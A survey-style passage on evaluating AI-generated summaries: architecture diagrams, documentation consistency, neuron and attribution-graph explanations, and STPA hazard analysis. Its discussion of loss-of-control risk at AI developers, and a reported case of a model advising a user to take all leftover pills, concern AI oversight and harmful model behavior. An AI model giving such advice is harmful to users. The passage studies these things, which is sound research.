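An architecture view is a diagram of a system's main parts and their connections that addresses a particular concern, such as how data flows. Drawing one is a hard test of summarization because the diagram must leave out nearly all the code. Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, had models produce 4,137 such diagrams for 340 repositories. Where the code was too long, a model summarized it recursively in two rounds. Another model drew the diagram from that summary, and a model judge compared it with one made by the project's developers.

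In every setup, 74 to 88 percent of the diagrams failed on completeness, and fewer than 2 percent fully met the standard. Some of these failures may reflect problems with the answer key. The researchers cite an analysis of about 15,000 architecture views in which 75 percent had never been updated, so an accurate diagram of the current code could fail because it doesn't match an outdated one. They also found that the judge was too strict in 26 percent of cases and often rejected valid simplifications.

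The judge's strictness is only part of the explanation. Two of the researchers rated diagrams for 22 repositories without knowing which system had made each one. ArchView, the researchers' own system, was the best overall, but they rated 18 percent of its diagrams accurate, 41 percent partly accurate and 41 percent inaccurate. They rated 91 percent of Claude Code's diagrams inaccurate. Claude Code tended to draw too many small pieces of code instead of the larger parts they belong to. The models tested were from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer ones may choose the right level of detail more often.

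Sathvika and colleagues argue that the quality of the diagrams depends on the quality of the summaries used to make them. This is plausible, but all the approaches worked from a summary, so the study can't separate what was lost in summarizing from what was lost in drawing the diagrams.

*CIAO* (De Luca, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) has no summarizing step but has some of the same difficulties. It gave GPT-5 a project's entire code, without comments, and had it write eight sections of an architecture document in parallel. Each of 22 developers judged the document for a repository they had worked on. Nineteen agreed that the section on components matched the code. The system overview drew four negative ratings and the section on the system's surroundings drew three, more than most sections did. These differences are small, but they suggest that a high-level description can go wrong even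 when the model has all the code. One likely reason is that code shows how a program works better than it shows what the program is for or who uses it.

The developers complained most often about errors in diagrams, with 32 remarks. Fourteen of the 22 would consider using the documentation in their own projects, but only 11 would use it as a reliable reference. Generating each document cost $1.19 and took three minutes on average, so having a developer correct one may be cheaper than writing it from scratch.

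Developers rated CIAO's documents, but nobody checked each claim against the code, and a developer can overlook an omission or approve a plausible mistake. Most participants were researchers whom De Luca and colleagues knew professionally. The repositories were also small, with a median of about 4,600 lines, while the smallest in CodeWiki's benchmark had 86,000. Many larger repositories would not fit into a model's context window.

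### When separate documents contradict each other

When a repository is split among agents, two of them may describe the same part differently, a problem that a single pass mostly avoids. In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check pairs of documents about components that depend on each other for conflicting descriptions. Across existing systems, it found conflicts in an average of 13 percent of the pairs. A model that merges two conflicting documents has to choose between them, usually without the code that would show which is right.

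MemDocAgent uses one agent with a shared memory of everything it has written. It documents each component after the components it depends on, and each module after its parts. Before accepting a new document, it splits the text into claims and uses a second model to look for contradictions with the documents for linked components. If that model finds too many, the agent revises the draft. This reduced contradictions by about three quarters. Documents that agree can still be wrong, because an early mistake could spread to every later document that has to match it. To limit this risk, the system compares new drafts only with documents that scored well in their own checks.

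Bae and colleagues also evaluated CodeWiki and DeepWiki on 20 Python repositories, checking claims against the code instead of the official documentation. The code supported 85 percent of the claims CodeWiki made when running on GPT-5-mini, 82 percent of DeepWiki's and 98 percent of MemDocAgent's. DeepWiki did better than CodeWiki on relevance and on naming the expected parts of the code, which reverses much of the earlier ranking. Hoang and colleagues had run CodeWiki on a different model, but the choice of measure probably matters too. The claim scores again come from a model judge, so they have the weaknesses described earlier.

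In another test, which needed no judge, the researchers deleted the body of each of 564 functions, leaving only its name and inputs, and had a model rewrite the function from the documentation. They then ran the project's own tests on the new code. With MemDocAgent's documentation, 46 percent of the functions worked on the first attempt, compared with 28 percent when they turned off the check for contradictions. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) similarly requires documentation to describe its code accurately and completely. Models predicted functions' outputs with 12.8 to 24.5 percent higher accuracy from documentation written to this standard than from human-written or other generated documentation.

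Running the code makes these tests more objective, but they favor long descriptions of single functions. Generated documentation sometimes did better than the developers' own in the rewriting test because the developers had written only short summaries. A system overview also has to be short, and nobody could rebuild thousands of functions from it. However, the results improved when the model also received documents about the module and the whole repository, which is indirect evidence that those documents contained useful information.

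### Giving the model a computed map

If a program can compute how a system fits together, a model may not need to infer it from prose. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026) tested this with a map derived from the files that specify how to build and test a project. The map averaged only about 5,200 tokens and lists the components, their dependencies, the tests that cover them and the outside software they use.

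Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, answered 30 questions about each of eight repositories, with and without the map. Each question had a fixed set of acceptable answers. A typical hard question was which components would be affected if a certain one failed to build. On average, the map raised accuracy from 87 to 97 percent and cut answering time by 54 percent. Accuracy rose most, from 68 to 84 percent, on a repository that combines several programming languages.

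The agents often misunderstood the structure without the map, and the errors that remained when they had it were more often in reasoning, such as overlooking a component that depends on the failed one only indirectly. An ordinary program could find every such component by following the map's arrows, so a builder could give the model the full list along with the map.

The test favored the map in some ways. Seven of the eight repositories were made for the experiment, and many of the questions asked for facts that the map states directly. The researchers also wrote some of the maps by hand, because their software could produce them for only one build system. Most organizations outside software have no equivalent of build files, so someone would have to record the dependencies first. Even a perfect dependency map would miss some dangers that arise when components interact, since two programs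 can interfere by using the same disk without either depending on the other.

### Wrong documentation and missing documentation

Someone writing an overview often has to choose between including a doubtful claim and leaving a gap. *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding* (Macke and Doyle, 2024) compared the effects of wrong and missing documentation. Macke and Doyle gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the code of 164 short functions and had the models write tests that predict each function's output. Some versions of the code had the correct comments, some had none, and some had comments from a different function.

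Wrong documentation did more harm than missing documentation. The share of GPT-4's tests that passed fell from 78.5 percent without comments to 68.1 percent with the wrong comments, and GPT-3.5's fell from 44.7 to 22.1 percent. Correct comments made no significant difference to either model's success rate, and removing some of their lines had little effect.

This is a reason to leave out doubtful claims, but the models in the experiment had the code, so they could do without the comments. Someone who has only a system overview can't look up a missing condition and may not realize there is one. The wrong comments were also unrelated to the code. A comment that is nearly right might mislead a model more, because nothing about it looks out of place, or less, because most of it is true.

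de Macedo and da Costa (2026), in *Reversa*, cite this finding as a reason to make uncertainty visible. Their system documents old software and labels each claim as confirmed or inferred, with gaps listed separately for a person to resolve. In a trial on a cash machine program written in COBOL, it produced 517 labeled claims and 10 gaps. The researchers had not yet finished checking that the rewritten program behaved like the original, so it is unclear whether the claims labeled as confirmed were more reliable than the others.

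## Tests on explanations of neural network components

A neural network is unusual among large systems because researchers can record everything that happens inside it, and can switch off any part and run the network again. But the recordings are only numbers, so someone still has to explain what each part does.

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually explain. For each token of text, a neuron combines numbers from earlier parts of the network into one number, its activation, and it "fires" when that number is far from zero. Other researchers explain features, which Anthropic (2025) defines as the interpretable building blocks a model uses in its computations. They usually find features by training a second model to represent the activity of many neurons as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once. For both neurons and features, a component explanation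 is a short note such as "fires on the names of pets".

### Writing and scoring an explanation of one neuron

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard method in a 2023 project that described every neuron in GPT-2. One model, the explainer, reads passages that make a neuron fire strongly and writes a short explanation. A second model, the simulator, gets only this explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

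Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "the dog chased a ball" are 0, 9, 2, 0 and 1. A simulator given the explanation "dogs" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the actual activations. A simulator given the explanation "verbs" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of −0.06.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the early OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The scores could also be too high, because half of the test passages were the ones that made the neuron fire most strongly and the rest were random.

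Suppose a neuron fires only on dogs but is labeled "animals". The label fits every passage in the first half of the test. If 1.8 percent of all text mentions some other animal, 25 random passages have a 64 percent chance of including none, in which case the test would not show that the label is too broad.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring explanations. One example involves a neuron that fires on pets, and uses six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that make the neuron fire. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either.

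| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores. Only overlap identifies the correct label. Researchers measure recall when they show people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This has been perhaps the most common test.

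Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scoring methods on image and language models, using neurons with known concepts. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they randomly removed half of the examples marked as matching the concept. To imitate one that is too broad, they doubled the number of marked examples by adding random ones. A good method should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often some of the methods did so.

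| Scoring method | Score fell for narrow labels | Score fell for broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all examples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 methods clearly passed. Most failures involved neurons that rarely fire, because a method that gives much weight to the many inputs where the neuron is inactive barely lowers its score for a wrong explanation. The sampling used in 2023 therefore made a sound measure unreliable. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and these tests cover only what makes a neuron fire, not how the neuron affects the model's output.

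A model can also revise a label after testing it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent write some texts that should activate a feature and some that shouldn't, then correct the feature's label. One feature's original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised label added that the text had to be informal French.

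Revised labels ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the model that wrote them. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions, so a revision could rank first up to 80 percent of the time by chance. These percentages are therefore weaker evidence for the method than the French example.

### How two small errors misdescribe a pathway

Labels for single components are more useful when researchers know how the components affect each other. An attribution graph shows which of a model's features, or internal parts, contributed to one output and how strongly they influenced one another. A well-known example uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Graphs of this prompt contain features related to Dallas, which activate features related to Texas, which help to produce "Austin". Even for a short prompt, a graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small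 Google model, usually contains 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers therefore group features with similar roles into supernodes and name each one, which takes an expert up to two hours per graph. This grouping summarizes the graph, and it can turn small errors in the labels into a false account of how the model produced its output.

Suppose that a medical chatbot contains two features connected in a graph. The first fires on doses of children's medicine, but its label is "medicine doses". The second makes the model recommend calling an ambulance, but its label is "advice to get medical help". The graph correctly shows that the first feature activates the second. A summarizer would write:

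> When a user mentions a medicine dose, the model advises getting medical help.

The accurate version is:

> When a user mentions a dose of children's medicine, the model recommends calling an ambulance.

If one in five questions about doses concerns a child, this pathway is inactive for the other four. A safety reviewer who trusts the summary would think the pathway also protects an adult who has taken too much. Both labels are only slightly too broad, and each would have perfect recall. Checking the summary against the labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the summary represents them faithfully.

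### How ADAG describes a graph automatically

In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the whole process, from finding the relevant neurons to naming the groups. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They could use neurons instead of learned features because they had found in an earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that explaining an output takes about as few neurons as features.

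**Tracing.** ADAG estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's five most likely next tokens:

contribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the total score of those five tokens changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is 0.3, its contribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. ADAG keeps neurons that contribute more than 0.5 percent of the total score, so if the total were 100, the threshold would be 0.5 and ADAG would keep this neuron. The contributions are approximations because the calculation treats the network as linear around one input.

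**Attribution profiles.** For each neuron and prompt, ADAG calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. Earlier methods mostly used the text near where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so labels based on nearby words may miss conditions set earlier in the text.

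**Clustering.** To group neurons, ADAG measures the similarity of their input lists, *a*, and of their output lists, *b*, and combines the two:

similarity = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The method sets negative values to zero. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore usually end up in different groups. With 16 groups, only 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

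Language models write several candidate descriptions of what activates each group and what it promotes. As in the OpenAI method, a simulator predicts the group's values from each candidate, and ADAG keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two best descriptions into a short label.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas prompt. The models averaged 0.774 and the expert 0.779 for descriptions of what activates a group. For descriptions of what a group promotes, the models scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. However, each model score was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure. The scores are for the longer descriptions, not the short labels in the final graph.

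The strongest test is to intervene on a group and see whether the output changes as its label suggests. Llama initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. When the researchers silenced the group labeled "capital city first token", the most likely answer became "Texas". When they silenced "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Both results fit the labels, but silencing most groups one at a time changed little.

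The researchers then applied ADAG to a failure they understood less well. When a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills, the model sometimes recommends taking them all. ADAG analyzed more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers silenced or doubled each group's activations and generated 50 answers each time. Without these changes, 28 percent of the answers were harmful.

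| Group's label | Harmful answers, silenced | Harmful answers, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaved as its label suggests, and the second showed that the user's complaint about "ridiculous" advice made harmful answers more likely. But someone reading only the labels would probably misjudge the last two groups, because silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them.

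Some evidence supported the first of these labels, since harmful answers were less common across the prompt variants when that group contributed more. The conflict may arise because ADAG traced only the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on the whole reply. An overview of a model's behavior should therefore report intervention results next to the labels.

### Grouping with a language model or fixed rules

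Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a much simpler approach on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups, and assigns the remaining features in batches of 50. A final pass merges similar groups and moves misplaced features. This resembles incremental updating, except that the model revises a list of groups instead of a summary. The whole process costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

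Patel and colleagues compared these automated groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a model read a group's description and had to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. For groups of similar size, it succeeded 81 percent of the time with the automated groups and 67 percent with the human ones. This test favors the automated groups because GPT-5 mini had formed them from such descriptions. In a second test, which used the texts that activate the features, both kinds of group scored 82 percent.

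The researchers then tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, like Texas in the Dallas example. The method produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and the graph for the last one didn't contain any. Silencing these groups made the right answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely, so the model was using them.

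The score of 97 shows that automated annotation can recover a step that researchers already expect. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar computations, where GPT-5 mini can't infer the missing step from the question. On arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. The method also groups features without using the connections between them, which are the main thing an attribution graph adds to a list of features.

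As a first test of open-ended search, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia snippets (the abstract on the conference website gives 200). GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and people reviewed the top 10 and found two worth reporting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Because people reviewed only the top 10, the number of interesting graphs among the rest is unknown.

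In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) grouped features by fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, and a program records where each feature fires in them. If a feature peaks on the same word in at least 80 percent of these prompts and never on another, the program treats it as a detector for that word. Other rules identify features for broader concepts, features for relationships, and "say X" features, which fire just before a particular word and make it more likely.

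Testing a feature on several prompts can correct a label that looked right on one. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", so it seemed to detect that word. In the other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". The program therefore labeled it as promoting "capital".

Birardi and Paulo checked their groups of features by suppressing the groups for one answer and amplifying the groups for another. For instance, they tried to make the model give Minnesota's capital as the answer to a question about a city in Indiana. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features.

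| Type of question | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labeled groups contained relevant features, but the success rates depend partly on a generous search. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups at various strengths and counted a success if any of them worked. The random features got a similar search over strengths. Rules let a person trace every label to a specific threshold, but the researchers set the thresholds by hand and didn't measure how much the results depend on them.

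### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Birardi and Paulo also used the Dallas prompt to measure how much of the computation their groups cover. "Replacement" is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that flows through the grouped features. "Completeness" is the share of the influence on the parts of the simplified graph that comes from grouped features.

| Annotation of the Dallas graph | Features grouped | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
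|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

About 70 percent of the influence bypassed the human-made groups, and 47 percent bypassed the automated ones. These figures cover one prompt and one small model, so they may not be typical. They are still a useful warning, because the story of Dallas, Texas and Austin seems complete to a reader even though it leaves out much of the influence.

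An intervention can succeed even if the explanation doesn't cover most of the computation. When the researchers tried to make the model give Austin as the capital of other states, the human-made groups of Texas features worked for 38 of 49 states and the automated groups for 40, even though the human-made groups carried much less of the influence. A few features can be enough to change an answer that many others normally help to produce.

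The graphs also leave out part of the mechanism by design. In a language model, attention determines which earlier tokens influence the current one. Birardi and Paulo's graphs take this selection as given, and ADAG doesn't trace how the model made it either. A graph can show that information about Dallas influenced the answer, but it can't fully explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

Researchers lose more when they cut a graph down to a manageable size. For their 100 questions, Patel and colleagues kept only the most influential features, up to about 40 percent of the total influence. They dropped the other 60 percent before GPT-5 mini formed any groups.

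### Whether single neurons are cleaner than researchers thought

Many researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (January 2026) found an average of about 2 to 5.5 distinct meanings per neuron in three language models, and argued that a single label is often too vague.

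Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disagrees. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditors include.

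According to Cammarata, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs arise when it gradually extends an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Other jobs seem unrelated because of poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

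Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent related concepts.

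These results may be compatible with *NeuronScope*, because Liu and colleagues counted the kinds of text that activate a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap looked at its effects. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. The texts have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect in both. Its description in the collection by Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John, so an overview built from that collection could omit the neuron's main effect.

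*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions that agents wrote for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A model judge used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a dog neuron, could also do well on this test. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

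For people who build overviews, the main benefit of neurons is that they are part of the model itself, so they don't depend on a second model that may reproduce the first imperfectly. A neuron's description can also be reused for many prompts. If most neurons have one main role, a short label needs fewer qualifiers, but it should cover both what activates the neuron and what the neuron contributes. Rare exceptions also matter. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

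### From one behavior to a whole model

None of these methods has produced an overview of a whole model. Patel and colleagues annotate one prompt at a time. ADAG can combine many prompts, but the prompts in these tests were closely related, such as questions about state capitals or variants of the pill request. Birardi and Paulo's four types of question all require the same kind of two-step recall. A supernode that means "Texas" in one graph may not contain the same features in another, so joining thousands of annotated graphs would require checking which supernodes match.

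The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron's activation was raised and when it was lowered. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron's activation raised, it claimed to be a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled all the replies, and no person has checked the labels. The library uses only one question, and a neuron may act differently on others.

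Someone would still have to merge the explanations in such a library into one overview. If each neuron's description took 20 tokens, describing the whole model would take about 8.8 million tokens, almost nine times the largest context window mentioned earlier. A 1,000-token overview could fit only one in every 8,800 descriptions. Cleaner neurons make each description more trustworthy but don't change this ratio.

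Larger models may be even harder to summarize. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single token would therefore have many more parts to summarize. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how well results from open models apply to leading labs' private ones.

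Two of the teams best placed to attempt a model-wide description have turned to other work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward more immediate problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating the causes of specific unwanted behaviors.

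## Whether summaries reveal hazards that arise only from interactions

Slightly inaccurate labels can combine into a false account of how a neural network works. Component explanations can also miss a danger even when every one is accurate, which is probably how NASA lost a spacecraft.

In December 1999, the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs about 1,500 meters above the planet. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and engineers knew from tests that unfolding could trigger a brief false signal. The software recorded that signal. When it began checking for touchdown, at about 40 meters, it treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The lander sent no data on its way down, so this is only the explanation a review board found most probable. If it is right, no component broke; the sensors behaved as they had in tests, and the software met its written requirements,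 which didn't mention the false signals.

A model could faithfully summarize two parts of a lander as "The leg sensors detect touchdown" and "The software shuts off the engines at touchdown," which together describe a safe landing.

### Leveson's accident model and the analysis based on it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to explain accidents of this kind. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), STAMP attributes most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that work as designed. Older methods, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to the parts that failed, so they can miss accidents in which no part failed.

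System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis based on this model. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

1. The analyst lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned can't accept, and hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must always meet.
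2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which people, organizations and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause a hazard. The answers are called unsafe control actions.
4. The analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action or hazard could come about.

In the water plant from the first section, one loss would be that the town has no clean water. Low pressure in the main pipe is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and the matching constraint is that pressure must stay above a set minimum. One command in the control structure is the control unit's signal to start the backup pump. STPA considers four ways this command could be unsafe.

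| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The pressure drops and the control unit does not start the pump. |
| It does harm | The control unit starts the pump while a worker is clearing the intake. |
| It comes at the wrong time | The control unit starts the pump only after pressure has fallen below the minimum. |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The control unit stops the pump before the main pump is running again. |

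In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why the command might be missing. One possible reason is a loss of power, so the analyst traces the control unit's supply and finds that it shares a circuit with the main pump. The analyst can then add a constraint that the control unit must have power even when the main pump does not.

STPA involves a lot of writing. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a system with only 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. That is 16 scenarios per command, so the work grows much more slowly than the number of possible combinations of components. But STPA covers only what the analyst has put in the diagram.

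The analysis can be worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources.

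Carlucci and colleagues also found system-level problems from documents alone. They combined AI companies' published safety policies with regulations and other public material to describe a typical developer of advanced AI, then used a method related to STPA to find about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone with authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

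An ordinary summary is unlikely to reveal a gap like this, because it describes what a document contains. If an overview names nobody who can reduce the use of a model, a reader can't tell whether the sources left this out or the summarizer did.

### Why a short summary can't reveal every overlap

Suppose a system has 1,000 components and 10,000 shared resources, such as files. Each component's document lists the resources the component writes to and is based on the assumption that no other component writes to them. All the lists are correct, but one file is on two of them, so those two components can overwrite each other's data.

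A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that could conflict and about 166 million groups of three. Groups of three matter when, for instance, three programs each need 40 percent of the same disk, because any two would fit but all three would not.

Overlaps between lists are hard to find from summaries because the reader doesn't have the lists. A program with all the lists can read through them once and report any resource that appears a second time, so the number of pairs isn't the main obstacle.

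Suppose there are only two components, and each one's list can be any combination of the 10,000 resources. A summary of the first list must always allow a reader who has the second list to determine whether the two overlap. If the second list contains only one resource, the reader learns whether that resource is on the first list. Repeating this for every resource would recover the entire first list, so the summary must contain all the information in that list. That takes 10,000 bits, one per resource to record whether it is on the list.

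Allowing some wrong answers helps less than one might expect. If the reader may be wrong with probability p, the minimum length is

(1 − H(p)) × 10,000 bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For an error rate of 10 percent, H is 0.47 and the minimum is about 5,300 bits. English prose carries roughly one bit per character, by an estimate that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951, so a 300-word summary carries only about 1,800 bits.

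If two AI agents have one list each, deciding reliably whether the lists overlap takes a total amount of communication proportional to the number of resources, however many messages they exchange. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this result in *The Probabilistic Communication Complexity of Set Intersection* (1992), and Razborov gave a simpler proof in *On the Distributional Complexity of Disjointness* (1992). Razborov's proof applies even if each list contains about a quarter of the resources and the two lists share at most one.

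These worst-case results show that no method of writing short summaries can reveal every hazard, but they don't mean that a summary will miss any particular one.

### When a summary can reveal an overlap

The problem is much easier when each component writes to only a few resources. If 1,000 components share almost none of the 10,000 resources, they can write to only about ten each on average. A list of eight resources takes about 106 bits, which fits easily into a 300-word summary.

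Merging removes much of this advantage. Suppose a model merges the summaries in groups of ten, leaving 100, then 10, then one. About 90 percent of all pairs of components don't come together until the last merge. By then, each summary covers 100 components and would have to name 800 resources. If each had room for only 200, chosen at random, the shared file would appear in both relevant summaries one time in 16. An interaction hazard is easier to lose than a single fact because both halves have to be kept.

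A builder who knows the type of hazard in advance can avoid this loss by recording the relevant field separately from the prose. A program can then copy every component's "writes to" list into one table and find all the duplicates. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) describes a similar approach for smart homes, where one automatic rule can set off another by, for example, changing the temperature. One model extracts each rule's trigger and action from its description, and ChatGPT identifies which physical property the rule affects. The system then checks the rules for two predefined types of conflict.

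Combined exposure is another hazard that a builder can plan for. US workplace rules call for dividing each substance's level by its limit and adding the results. For substances with similar effects, a total above 1 is a concern even if no single level exceeds its limit. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found that five older models, including GPT-4o, rarely warned about such combinations. In one case, four air-quality readings were each about 80 percent of the limit, for a total of 3.2. The same models almost always noticed when a single reading exceeded its limit.

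This is weak evidence about what models can do. No specialist checked the answer key, and the four substances may not be similar enough to be added together. Many warnings about readings that were plainly too high also got low marks under the strict scoring. In any case, an ordinary program can do the addition.

The remaining way to find hazards that nobody has anticipated is to return to the original documents. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, describe a system for a related task, finding conflicts between sections of police policy. A model judged about 4,800 pairs for $13. At that rate, checking all 499,500 pairs in the example would cost about $1,350, which is affordable, but checking all groups of three would cost about $450,000.

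False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless pairs, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms for one real conflict. Returning to the sources therefore works best when something else narrows the search, such as STPA's questions or a computed dependency map.

### Language models as hazard analysts

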